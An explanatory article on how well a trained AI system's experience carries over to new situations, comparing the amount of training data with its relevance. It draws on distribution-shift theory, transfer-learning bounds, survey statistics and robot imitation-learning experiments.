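# How an AI system's past experience carries over to new situations: amount compared with relevance

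## What counts as experience, and what counts as a new situation

In machine learning, generalisation is a trained system's ability to handle cases that were not in its training. Every useful system needs some of it. A spam filter has to classify messages written after it was built, and a household robot has to work in rooms its makers never saw. How well such a system performs depends on its past experience, which can vary in amount (how many examples it learned from) and in relevance (how far those examples help with the case at hand). People disagree about how far a larger amount can make up for poor relevance.

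### From examples to parameters

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are long calculations containing many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. Developers first gather training examples, such as captioned images, passages of text, or demonstrations (recordings of a person guiding a robot arm through a job). A training program then runs the network on a small batch of examples at a time, scores each output with a loss function (a measure of how bad the answer was), and shifts the parameters slightly to lower the loss.

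*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an open online textbook, gives the reasoning behind this. Developers want a low average loss over the whole population of cases, a quantity that statisticians call the risk. They can't compute it, because they never hold the whole population. So they minimise the average over the n examples they do hold, the empirical risk:

empirical risk = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

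Here x is an input, y is the right answer for it, f is the network and L is the loss. To find out how good a stand-in this average was, developers test the network on examples held out of training. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) define the generalisation gap as the average loss on test data minus the average loss on training data. They caution that a system that guesses at random on both has a gap of zero, so a small gap alone doesn't prove that a system is good.

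Other systems learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. The system acts in an environment (a game, a simulated kitchen), receives rewards, and adjusts its parameters to earn more. Its experience comes in episodes, each a complete attempt at a task. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out the usual formal model, in which each episode starts with a randomly chosen context, such as a game level or the layout of a room, that stays fixed until the episode ends. An agent can therefore run a million episodes in a single context. Procgen, for example, is a set of video games that OpenAI built for research. In the standard procedure, as Kirk and colleagues describe it, an agent trains on 200 fixed levels of a game, for as many episodes as the researchers like, and is then tested on the full range of levels that the game can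 generate.

After training, the parameters usually stay as they are. The textbook's example is a cat door with a built-in cat detector, which the maker ships to a customer and never updates. But a system with frozen parameters can still take in information while it works. A language model reads whatever the user puts in its prompt, including documents about events later than its training. A robot whose control program receives the history of the current episode can find out in the first minute that a drawer sticks, and pull harder in the second. None of this changes a parameter, and when the session ends the information is gone unless something stores it. (Developers can also resume training on fresh data, and some systems do so continuously. That is more training.)

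The distinction matters when interpreting any test. If a robot succeeds in a strange kitchen because somebody supplied a floor plan, its success is partly due to the floor plan. The distinction isn't completely sharp, since the robot presumably learned to use floor plans in training. Researchers who want to isolate what training contributed run zero-shot tests, which Kirk and colleagues define as allowing no further training in the test environments and no data from them.

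### Count, diversity and relevance

Suppose an engineer wants a robot to put away clean dishes and can record up to 1,000 demonstrations. She could record all 1,000 in one kitchen, or 10 in each of 100 kitchens. Both sets have the same number of examples, but the second is much more diverse, meaning that its examples include more kinds of situation.

Relevance is how much a past example helps determine the right response in a new case. The engineer can't judge it from her dataset alone, because it depends on where the robot goes next. If the robot moves to the flat next door, which the same builder fitted out to the same plan, nearly all of the 1,000 single-kitchen demonstrations are relevant, while the hundred-kitchen set may have few or no examples with that type of cupboard latch. If the robot moves to a farmhouse with a wooden plate rack above the sink, the single-kitchen set still helps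 with gripping plates but contains nothing about racks. If one of the hundred kitchens had a rack, the ten demonstrations from that kitchen are more useful for learning to use one than the other 990 combined.

Diversity makes a set of demonstrations more likely to include something relevant, but doesn't guarantee it. All hundred kitchens could be in new-built flats, with no plate rack in any of them. They could also vary in layout but all contain the same brand of plate, making the set diverse in one respect and uniform in another. The number of demonstrations matters too, because ten may be too few to learn an awkward grip, however many kitchens the engineer visits.

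### Degrees of newness

The training distribution is the mix of situations from which the training examples came, including how often each occurs. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) formally defines test data as in-distribution when inputs and right answers occur together with exactly the same probabilities as in training, and as out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Taken literally, this makes almost any real use of a system OOD, since frequencies always drift a little. For a single new case, the practical question is whether similar situations occur often, rarely or never in the training distribution.

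*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese road sign is outside the conditions the makers designed the car for. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the detector may never learn it from only a few training images, so the sign is still unfamiliar to the detector. The paper adds that a detector can also miss a sign because of the training settings its developers chose. A failure therefore doesn't by itself prove a shortage of data.

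When a situation can be described by a few numbers, researchers can say more exactly what is new about it. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "interpolation" for test values within the range of the training values and "extrapolation" for test values outside it. A single situation can involve both, such as a kitchen with counter heights within the training range but a floor more slippery than any in training.

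When each case is described by many numbers, almost all new cases can fall outside the data. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the strict geometric definition, which counts a new case as inside the data only if it falls within their convex hull (in two dimensions, the shape that a rubber band makes around a set of pins). The paper cites a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, enclosing a typical new point takes around 2^(d/2)/d examples. That is about 11 trillion at d = 100, and a small colour photograph has some 3,000 dimensions. The paper also tests ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using a trained network's internal representations. With 10 dimensions of those representations, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share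 was 26% with 20 dimensions and 1% with 30.

On the strict definition, practically every photograph is new, including the many that image classifiers get right. Distance from the training data is more informative. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) puts the extent of extrapolation for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, at about 27% of the diameter of the training set's convex hull, which is outside the hull but not far outside. Researchers who build detectors for unfamiliar data also distinguish near from far out-of-distribution (OOD) cases. In *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), on medical records, a near case might be an elderly patient when the training patients were young, and a far case comes from a different dataset. Multiplying one measurement in a familiar record by 10, then 100, then 1,000 seems to turn a near case gradually into a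 far one.

Developers train large language models on so much of the web that hardly anyone can say what is missing. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between in- and out-of-distribution as having become blurry for these models. One way around this is to build a model whose training data is completely known. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses models trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written stories that should contain no typing errors. The researchers then put one typo into each of a chosen percentage of the words, so a higher percentage made the text less familiar to the models.

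### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the mix of situations in training and the mix in use. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) sorts these shifts by which probabilities change and which stay the same. Here P(x) is how often each input occurs, P(y) is how often each right answer occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of an answer given the input.

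In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the rule linking inputs to answers, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, a program trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs might be shown cartoons, where the correct label for a cat is still "cat". Another example is a camera system that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night.

In **label shift**, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, the frequencies of the outcomes, P(y), change, but what each outcome looks like, P(x|y), stays the same. Diseases are the usual example. Suppose 80% of flu patients have a fever and 20% of other patients do. In winter, half the patients at a clinic have flu, so out of 100 patients, 40 have a fever and flu, 10 have a fever without flu, and a fever means flu four times in five. In summer, only 10 in 100 have flu, so 8 have a fever and flu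 and 18 have a fever without flu. A program that learned in winter to diagnose flu from a fever will be wrong about most feverish patients in summer, even though fever is as common as before both among patients with flu and among those without it.

In **concept shift**, the right answer for the same input changes. The textbook chapter gives the example of soft drinks in the United States, where the correct name for the same drink varies by region. It also gives an extreme case in which all cats are now called dogs and all dogs are called cats. The pictures of the animals stay the same, so studying the pictures alone could not reveal the change. More examples from before the change would only make the system more confident in the old answer.

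Researchers use these terms differently, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues were already complaining about this when they wrote. Tamang and colleagues, for instance, also count the arrival of a new category as concept shift. Several things can also change at once, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered the problem impossible to solve when both the inputs and the rule change. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, found that the usual definition of concept shift fails when the inputs in training and in use do not overlap, because an input that never occurred in training has no old answer to compare with the new one.

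### Why looking alike is a poor guide

Similarity is how close a past example is to a new case on some stated measure. For text, the simplest method is to look for runs of identical words or characters, which finds copies but misses paraphrases. Another method uses a neural network to turn each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures the distance between the lists. Embeddings can place a paraphrase near its original, but the distances depend on the network that made them.

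Other measures compare whole collections. Chen and Xia use optimal transport, which treats two distributions as heaps of earth and measures the least total effort needed to reshape one into the other. The textbook describes a method that needs no geometry, which is to train a second program to tell training inputs from new inputs. If that program does no better than chance, it has detected no difference between the two sets.

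None of these measures relevance directly. Tamang and colleagues describe a classifier trained to recognize cats and dogs. A fox looks like a dog, but labeling it "dog" would be wrong. "Dog" is the right label for a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, even though the picture looks unlike the training pictures of dogs on grass. Similar cases arise for a robot in a kitchen. Two cupboards with identical doors may open differently, one by a pull and the other by a push that releases a catch, so a thousand demonstrations on the first would teach the robot the wrong movement for the second. A blue plate looks different from a white one but goes into the rack the same way.

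Kirk and colleagues use stacking blocks to illustrate the many ways experience can carry over. A robot that has mastered the basics might stack the blocks in a new arrangement, build higher than it did in training, or handle blocks of a new colour, since colour doesn't affect how they balance. In each case the robot applies a rule it already learned to a new scene. Similarity is still worth measuring because cases that look alike often share a rule. Relevance is harder to measure because it depends on the rule the system is trying to learn.

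### Two positions

One position holds that enough data will solve most of the problem, and there are two arguments for it. The first is coverage. When training and use share a distribution, a large sample approximates it well, and, as Tamang and colleagues set out, the empirical risk converges on the true risk. Statistical theory can put bounds on the remaining error. If developers then widen the collection until it takes in most of what people write or photograph, truly unfamiliar cases become rare. The second argument is that large and varied data teach general rules, because a system that has to get thousands of kitchens right with one set of parameters does better to learn how cupboards work than to memorise each one. Balestriero and colleagues lend this some support: if successful image classifiers are nearly always working outside the hull of their data, then being enclosed by past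 examples can't be what makes them succeed. (Their result leaves open that the new images were close by, which is a weaker kind of novelty than a farmhouse plate rack.)

The opposing position accepts all of this for familiar cases but not for unfamiliar ones, where it holds that more data of the wrong kind does not help. The textbook describes a company that trained a roadside detector partly on scenes from a video-game engine. The detector did very well on test scenes from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with one texture and the detector had learned the texture. The texture was a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in training but not elsewhere. A million more scenes with the same texture would have reinforced the shortcut. Several of the textbook's writers also encountered the problem at a startup developing a blood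 test for a disease of older men. The startup had taken its healthy blood samples from university students, so a program could separate sick from healthy almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet.

Developers can correct for some mismatches by giving extra weight to training examples that are more common in use than they were in training. Each example's weight is its probability in use divided by its probability in training. This doesn't work for a case that never occurs in training, because the divisor is zero and there are no examples to give extra weight to.

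Both sides expect more data to help when the situation hasn't changed, and neither has reason to think a system could learn a new name for a soft drink from old examples. They disagree about whether data become more relevant as they grow in amount, and about whether a system that fits its data well has found a rule or a shortcut. Driverless taxis are an obvious place to look for evidence, because their fleets add ordinary miles far faster than unusual ones. But everyday records rarely settle the matter, because larger datasets tend to be more diverse. For example, anyone who has recorded a million kitchen demonstrations has almost certainly been in more than one kitchen.

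## What statistical theory says about sample size and similarity

Everyday records seldom separate the amount of experience from its relevance, but mathematicians can separate them in theory. They hold the mismatch between training and use constant, let the number of examples grow without limit, and calculate how much error remains.

### When new cases come from the training distribution

Suppose an engineer has a finished classifier, a program that sorts images into two classes, and wants to know its error rate. She runs it on n labelled images and counts the mistakes. If the images come independently from the distribution that the classifier will meet in use, only luck separates her count from the true rate. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the luck. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, build on it, and for a single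 classifier it is:

Pr[ |measured error − true error| ≥ t ] ≤ 2 × exp(−2nt²)

With 1,000 images, the measured rate falls within 4.3 percentage points of the true rate at least 95% of the time. With 100,000 images, it falls within 0.43 points. The error from chance shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, so a hundred times the data divides it by ten.

A training program chooses among a huge family of possible classifiers, and some of them will fit the examples by luck. The usual measure of a family's capacity for lucky fits is its VC dimension, the largest number of cases to which its members can assign every possible combination of answers. A linear classifier that adds up 1,600 weighted word counts has a VC dimension of 1,601. For a family with VC dimension V and n training examples, the error from chance is at most about √(V/n), leaving out constants and logarithms. It falls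 faster, roughly as V/n, if some member of the family gets every case right. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) restate the 1989 theorem behind that faster rate in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

This is the strongest part of the case for amount. With enough examples from the right distribution, a developer with no insight into the problem can train a classifier that performs as close as she likes to the best one in the family, although under the square-root rule, halving the error from chance requires four times as much data.

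### When they come from somewhere else

Now let the training examples come from one distribution, the source, and the cases in use from another, the target. Ben-David and colleagues proved that every classifier in the family satisfies

target error ≤ source error + ½ d(source, target) + λ

The source error is the classifier's true error rate on the training distribution.

Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of source cases and some fraction of target cases. The largest gap between those two fractions, over all pairs of classifiers, is ½d, where d is the distance between source and target. If two roadside detectors disagree on 1% of daytime images (the source) and 30% of night images (the target), ½d is at least 0.29. Daytime examples give a training program almost no basis for choosing between these detectors, even though the choice matters a great deal at night.

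The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error (source plus target) that any single classifier can achieve. It is small when one classifier works well on both. In the earlier example, where the cat and dog labels are swapped, every classifier gets wrong after the swap whatever it got right before. Its two error rates therefore add up to 100%, so λ is 1 and the upper limit is uninformative, because no error rate can exceed 100%.

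The proof compares the trained classifier with the best joint classifier, h*. The trained classifier can be wrong about a target case only if h* is also wrong about it or the two disagree, so its target error is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most ½d, by the definition of d. The two can disagree on a source case only if at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. The trained classifier's target error is therefore at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s source and target errors.

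More source examples help only with the first term, by letting training find a classifier with a lower source error and by bringing the measured error closer to the true one. No number of source examples changes d or λ, because these depend on the two distributions and the family of classifiers. Unlabelled examples from both distributions let a developer estimate d more precisely, but they don't reduce it. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a coarser version of the bound in which n appears only in a √(V/n) term, not in the terms for distance and differences in labelling. If the source error is 5%, ½d is 10 points and λ is 2 points, the bound is 17%. Even if unlimited source data removed the source error completely, the bound would still be 12%.

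Often a developer also has a few labelled examples from the target. Ben-David and colleagues studied how to divide the weight between these and the larger source set. Let A be the total mismatch, which is ½d plus λ plus a small allowance for estimating d. They found that once there are more than about V/A² target examples, ignoring the source data minimises their bound, even if there is an infinite amount of it. With V = 1,601 and A = 0.715, the threshold is about 3,130 target examples. This is because a biased source can't reduce the error below a certain level, and 3,130 target examples are enough to get below it.

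Ben-David and colleagues chose those values to resemble an experiment on Amazon reviews. The task was to judge whether clothing reviews were positive or negative, after training on a mixture of clothing reviews and reviews of other goods such as books, DVDs and kitchenware. Sources at a greater estimated distance from clothing gave higher error, and the best weight for clothing reviews rose as more of them became available. The weighting that minimised the bound also gave low error in practice. However, the bound was useless for predicting the actual error rate. For books and DVDs, the distance term alone exceeded one half, which is the error rate of random guessing. They acknowledged that they had far too little data for meaningful numbers and wanted to check whether the relationships held.

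### What reweighting costs

If the right answers are the same in training and in use, reweighting the training examples to match the mix in use makes their average loss an estimate of the average loss in use. The weighted average is noisier, so it needs more examples to be as precise as an unweighted one.

Take a driving dataset of 1,000,000 images, 99% from the day and 1% from the night, for a car that will spend half its time driving in each. A night image gets a weight w of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and a day image gets 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505. Since every night image counts fifty times, so does whatever is odd about it. If the loss on a single image has variance σ², the weighted average over n images has variance

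σ² × E[w²] / n

where E[w²] is the mean of the squared weights. A plain average over m images with the right mix has variance σ²/m. The two are equally precise when

m = n / E[w²]

and this m is the effective sample size, the number of ideally chosen examples that would be as informative as the set at hand. In the driving dataset

E[w²] = 0.01 × 50² + 0.99 × 0.505² ≈ 25 + 0.25 = 25.25

so the million images are worth about 39,600. The same factor appears in the version of Hoeffding's inequality that Ben-David and colleagues proved for weighted data from two groups. The calculation assumes that losses vary as much by day as by night. If they vary more at night, which seems likely, the effective number is lower, and in the extreme case it approaches 20,000.

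Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 10,000 night images. Adding another 99 million day images would raise the effective number from 39,600 to just under 40,000, and no further supply of day images could take it past that ceiling. Adding 10,000 night images would raise it to about 78,400. (Driverless taxi fleets face a similar imbalance between ordinary miles and unusual ones.)

Rare examples can also be enough without any weights, if some classifier in the family makes no errors. Aaronson and colleagues prove a version of the 1989 theorem for this case. Their guarantee depends on how much rarer an event can be in training than in use, counting only events common enough in use to matter. Night images are 50 times rarer in the driving dataset than they will be on the road, so the guarantee requires somewhat more than 50 times as many examples as it would if the training mix matched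 the road. That is a lot of data, but a developer can sometimes collect it.

If there are no night images, both methods fail, because there are none to reweight and the multiplier in the theorem becomes infinite. Increasing the number of day images from a thousand to a billion doesn't change this.

A developer who can choose the training mix in advance might therefore want to include unusual cases, but Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, show that this also has a drawback. They study models that work out a new task from a few examples in the prompt. In their main bound, the gap between performance on the training tasks and on new tasks from the same mix shrinks as one over the square root of the number of training tasks. A heavy-tailed mix, in which extreme tasks are relatively common, makes it easier for a model to identify an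 unfamiliar task from the prompt, but makes the model less accurate on new tasks when training data are scarce. Their experiments supported this trade-off, but used numerical prediction problems, which are very different from ordinary text.

### Samples that nobody drew at random

Reweighting requires the developer to know how the training mix differs from the mix in use. For most large collections nobody does, because people chose whether to upload a photograph or answer a questionnaire. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error that results when a statistician estimates a population's average from whichever members happened to be recorded:

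sample average − population average = r × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity across the population, and r is the correlation across the whole population between a person's value and whether that person was recorded. Meng calls r the data defect correlation. The formula is plain algebra and holds however the sample arose, as long as the recorded answers are true.

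Meng's main example is the 2016 American presidential election. From a large academic survey, he estimated r at about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump, meaning that Trump's supporters were very slightly less likely to report their preference. Suppose that 1% of the electorate responds, about 2.3 million people, and that the true split is even. With that correlation, about 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of other voters respond. His share in the sample is then 47.5%, an error of 2.5 points. A random sample of 400 people also has a typical error of 2.5 points, so the 2.3 million answers are about as accurate as 400 random ones, a 99.98% reduction in effective sample size.

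Worse, a statistician who treated the sample as random would report a margin of error of about 0.06 points and be almost certain of a wrong figure. Adding respondents with the same bias would narrow the margin without correcting the figure.

Population size matters here, contrary to the usual teaching about surveys. Random selection keeps r down to roughly one over the square root of the population, which is about 0.00008 for the people who voted in 2016. Nothing in self-selection makes r shrink this way. If r stays the same as the population grows, a sample covering a given fraction of the population becomes less and less accurate relative to a random sample of the same size. Meng calculates that if r is 0.05, a correlation many researchers would call negligible, an estimate based on answers from half of the American electorate (115 million people) would be no more accurate than one based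 on 400 randomly selected people.

The formula applies to any quantity that can be averaged, including a classifier's loss. The error rate on photographs that people chose to upload can therefore differ from the error rate on all photographs. Meng's point that the correlation depends on the question also applies to classifiers, so a collection may be excellent for one purpose and poor for another. Nobody can estimate the correlation from the sample alone, as Meng also notes, because every item in the sample was recorded. Meng restricts his claims to population averages and leaves predictions about individuals to a sequel.

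Survey estimates of vaccination can be checked against official dose counts. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of Indian adults with the official vaccination register between May and September 2021. The COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey had a median of 25,000 respondents and was not a random sample. CVoter had a median of 2,700 and used a deliberate sampling design. Both overstated the share of adults with a first dose, the large survey by 37% on average and the small one by 14%. The large survey's estimates were already weighted to correct for known differences between respondents and the population, but the weighting evidently missed something important. A deliberate sampling design reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, since the small survey's estimates were also too high.

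*Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, a study of 34 German vaccination surveys, found that 29 of them differed from the benchmark by more than chance would explain. The eight surveys that began in the first half of 2021 had a median error of 2.6 points, compared with 9.8 points for all 34, and seven of those eight were too low. Across all 34, most of the significant errors were overestimates. A correction based on the early surveys could therefore have raised later estimates that were already too high.

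### An exchange rate between source and target examples

Effective sample sizes turn a quantity of poor data into a smaller quantity of good data. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, do this for training itself, with a number they call the transfer exponent, ρ. It concerns excess error, meaning how much worse a classifier does than the best one in its family. The exponent is the smallest ρ for which, with some constant C, every classifier in the family satisfies

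(excess target error)^ρ ≤ C × excess source error

If ρ is 1, a classifier with a small excess error on the source has a proportionately small one on the target. If ρ is 2 and C is 1, a classifier with an excess error of 1% on the source can have an excess error as high as 10% on the target, because 0.1² = 0.01.

It follows that n source examples are worth about n^(1/ρ) target examples. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) gives the same formula. With ρ = 2, a million source examples are worth about a thousand target examples, and it takes four million to match two thousand. A developer who already has 5,000 target examples gains about as much from a million source examples as from another thousand target examples. These figures leave out constants, logarithms and the VC dimension, and they hold only if the labels are equally noisy in the source and target data. If the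 noise differs, the exponent 1/ρ is multiplied by a further factor that favours a source with cleaner labels.

One of Hanneke and Kpotufe's examples shows where an exponent of 2 could come from. Suppose the right answer flips at a cut-off on some scale, such as the moisture level above which stored grain spoils. Target cases are spread evenly along the scale, but source examples thin out steadily toward the cut-off and vanish at it. A classifier that puts the cut-off too high by a small amount t misclassifies a share of target cases proportional to t, but a share of source cases proportional only to t². A million source examples place the cut-off about as precisely as a thousand evenly spread ones would, because most of them, though accurate and up to date, concern grain that is obviously dry or obviously wet.

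In the same example, reversing the direction changes the exponent. Training on evenly spread cases and then meeting the thinned-out ones gives ρ = 1, with almost no loss. An ordinary distance is the same in both directions, so it can't capture this difference. The exponent can even be below 1. If source examples crowd around the cut-off, or come from a laboratory with cleaner labels than the real world provides, each may be worth more than a target example. With ρ = ½, a thousand source examples would be worth a million target examples. A skilfully chosen unrepresentative sample can therefore be more useful than a representative one.

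The exponent also affects cost. Suppose a target example costs 100 times as much as a source example and ρ is 2. Ignoring constants again, matching the value of 50 target examples takes 2,500 source examples, which cost half as much. Matching the value of 1,000 target examples takes a million source examples, which cost ten times as much. Cheap, loosely relevant data therefore save money at first but become more expensive than target data as the developer's demands rise. Hanneke and Kpotufe give a procedure that buys both kinds in growing batches and stops at close to the lowest possible cost, without requiring the value of ρ. They describe their methods as theoretical, and anyone who wants an exchange rate between two real text collections has to measure it by training models.

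The exponent ρ is finite only if the best classifier for the source is also a best classifier for the target. If the right answers have changed so much that this is no longer true, ρ is infinite, and by the exchange rate extra source examples add nothing. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that source data may still help up to a point, but their guarantee then includes a penalty equal to the excess target error of the source's best classifier. More source examples can't reduce this penalty, just as they can't reduce λ.

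### How much weight the bounds can bear

All of these guarantees cover the worst case. Ben-David and colleagues' bound is an upper limit, so a large distance means that failure is possible but not certain. Hanneke and Kpotufe also prove lower limits, but these show only that every learning method does badly on at least one pair of distributions. The pair a developer faces may be much easier.

The limit can be very far from the actual outcome. Hanneke and Kpotufe consider a source spread evenly from 0 to 2 and a target spread evenly from 0 to 1, with the true cut-off at ½. Half of the source examples fall outside the target's range, but the error still falls at the same rate as with target data, though about twice as many examples are needed. Yet the older kind of distance is ¼ here, which suggests that the error might never fall below 25%.

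Aaronson and colleagues give a more everyday example. A network learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs whose top-left pixel is always red, and is then shown one where that pixel is yellow. The bound guarantees nothing here, even though no practitioner would expect the change to cause trouble. The network could represent one classifier that goes by the animal, and another that does the same but swaps its answer whenever the pixel is yellow. The two agree on every training photograph and disagree on every photograph with a yellow pixel, so ½d takes its maximum value of 1. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that the condition for a useful Ben-David bound is virtually never met in the cases people care about.

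The VC dimensions of modern networks are typically far too large, compared with the number of training examples, for the standard theorems to explain how well the networks do even on familiar data. The theory is therefore better for identifying which quantities matter than for predicting how large a given network's error will be.

### Cases that training never included

A more basic difficulty in the pixel example is that both classifiers fit the training photographs perfectly, so nothing in the data favours the sensible one. The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same puzzle in 1946 with the invented word "grue", which in Aaronson and colleagues' version means green until January 1, 2030 and blue afterwards. Every green emerald found so far is as good evidence that emeralds are grue as that they are green. Finding more emeralds before 2030 would not help. Anyone who expects emeralds to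 stay green is relying on both the evidence and an assumption about which rules are likely.

Learning can transfer even when the source and target data don't overlap at all, given a suitable assumption about the possible rules. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe a case where the source examples lie on one sphere and the target cases lie on a larger or smaller sphere with the same centre, as if every measurement had been multiplied by the same number. Reweighting doesn't work here because no target case is similar enough to a source example. But if the classifier's boundary is a flat surface through the centre, a point and its rescaled copy always get the same answer. The transfer exponent is then 1, and source examples are as useful as target examples.

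Aaronson and colleagues propose an assumption meant to apply more widely, namely that the true rule is sparse. A rule is k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the features that describe each case. "Emeralds are green" depends on one feature, the kind of stone. "Emeralds are grue" depends on two, because it also needs the date. Let the training program consider only k-sparse rules, and let V now be the VC dimension of the rules available for any k given features. If F is the total number of features and ε is the error the developer will tolerate, then leaving out logarithmic factors the number of examples she needs is about

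(V + k log F) / ε

With that many examples, it is very likely that every k-sparse rule that fits them all will have an error of at most ε. This holds on the training distribution and on any other distribution that matches it on the features that the learned rule and the true rule use. The new cases can differ in any way on all other features. Irrelevant features add little to the number of examples needed, since log F only doubles when F goes from a thousand to a million. If the match on the used features is only approximate, the developer needs more examples, in proportion to how much rarer the relevant combinations were in training than in the new cases.

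For example, if the way to rack a plate depends on its shape and weight, and a kitchen robot's learned rule uses only those, the robot can rack blue plates as well as white ones even if every training plate was white. But the training plates need to have the same mix of shapes and weights as the plates the robot will meet. The same requirement applies to any other feature that matters, so if the type of rack matters, the theorem doesn't make the farmhouse plate rack any easier.

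The match has to cover the features of the learned rule as well as those of the true one, and this is where the assumption is weakest. The roadside detector, for example, learned the single texture in a video-game engine. A rule based on one texture is about as sparse as a rule can be, and it fitted the training scenes, so a preference for sparse rules would have favoured it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because real roadsides don't match the game's on texture and the guarantee never applied. But to know that it didn't apply, the developers would have had to know which features their detector was using and that those features looked different in the real world. The theorem also depends on describing cases by sensible features. Aaronson and colleagues partly deal with this by extending the result to rules that depend on a few combinations of features.

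The researchers illustrate the idea with census data. They trained a program to predict whether people in California earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on people in Texas. The data covered 81,451 Californians and 58,797 Texans, with 711 columns, of which only 287 came from the features normally used for this task. The researchers kept the number of training examples the same and varied a penalty that makes a model use fewer columns. With about 100 columns, accuracy (averaged over high and low earners) was 87.5% on held-out Californians and 86.8% on Texans. With about 700 columns, it was 87.6% in California and 77.3% in Texas.

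The two models learned from equally many examples and were indistinguishable on familiar data, but their scores differed by more than nine points on unfamiliar data. Using fewer columns did not always help: a model with 8 columns reached only 81.7% in Texas. Aaronson and colleagues call the result an association. They measured how much each column's distribution differed between the states, one column at a time, while their theorem requires the joint distribution of the relevant columns to match, and they could not know which columns the true rule uses. Part of the drop may also come from how they prepared the data. Columns for categories that occurred only in California contained only zeros for Texans, and a model that could use all 711 columns could have come to depend on them.

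## Robot experiments that vary the number and the variety of demonstrations

Researchers can use real robots to test the effects of the amount and variety of demonstrations separately. In imitation learning, a demonstrator either steers the robot or holds a gripper like the robot's, while a camera and sensors record the view and the movements. A network learns from these recordings to take the view at any moment and produce roughly the movement that the demonstrator made next. Roboticists call the finished control program a policy.

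Researchers who collect robot demonstrations choose how many rooms to record in, how many bottles or towels to use, and how often to repeat the task with each. They can therefore change one of these numbers and keep the others the same, which is hardly possible with text from the web. They can also easily guarantee that a test is new by using a room and a bottle that were not in any of the demonstrations.

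### Thirty-two rooms and thirty-two bottles

A team based mainly at Tsinghua University varied the number and variety of demonstrations in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), using over 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 trials on a real robot arm. Most of the work concerned two tasks. In one, the robot picks up a drinks bottle, tilts it over a mug and sets it down on a red coaster. The cap stayed on during tests. In the other, the robot picks up a computer mouse and places it facing forwards on a mouse pad.

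For each task, the team ran three experiments. The first varied the objects within one room, the second varied the rooms with one object, and the third varied both, with a different object in each room. Each experiment had up to 32 settings, and the team recorded 120 demonstrations in each setting, most of them usable. They then trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 settings, using between one in 32 and all of the demonstrations from each setting. After leaving out combinations with too few demonstrations, they had 21 policies per experiment.

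Every test used rooms or objects that did not appear in training. Testers gave each step of a task between 0 and 3 points, and the team divided the total by the maximum, so a perfect score is 1. To keep the testers impartial, the team shuffled the order of the policies and started them all from the same positions.

When both the room and the object were new, a policy trained in one setting was close to useless, scoring 0.05 at pouring and 0.13 at placing the mouse. With 32 settings the scores were 0.88 and 0.92. The improvement roughly followed a power law:

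1 − score ≈ β × X^α

Here X is the number of settings, and β and α are constants fitted to the results, with α negative. Under this law, each doubling of X removes the same fraction of the remaining gap to a perfect score. That fraction averaged about a third for pouring and nearly two fifths for the mouse task over the five doublings from 1 to 32 settings. The team calculated from their fit that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 settings. They didn't test this estimate, which extrapolates far beyond the six data points and depends on the assumption that more settings could eventually remove every error.

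The robots handled new objects better than new rooms. Training on eight objects was enough for a score of about 0.8 on unseen objects in the same room, whereas training in eight rooms gave scores of 0.69 and 0.60 in unseen rooms.

Extra demonstrations in the same settings stopped helping early. The team's largest collection covered 16 rooms with four objects in each. The pouring score rose from 0.48 with 64 demonstrations to 0.78 with 800, but was 0.73 with 6,400. The mouse task showed the same pattern, going from 0.29 to 0.66 and then 0.63. With one object per room, performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per room, or 400 for 8 rooms, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32.

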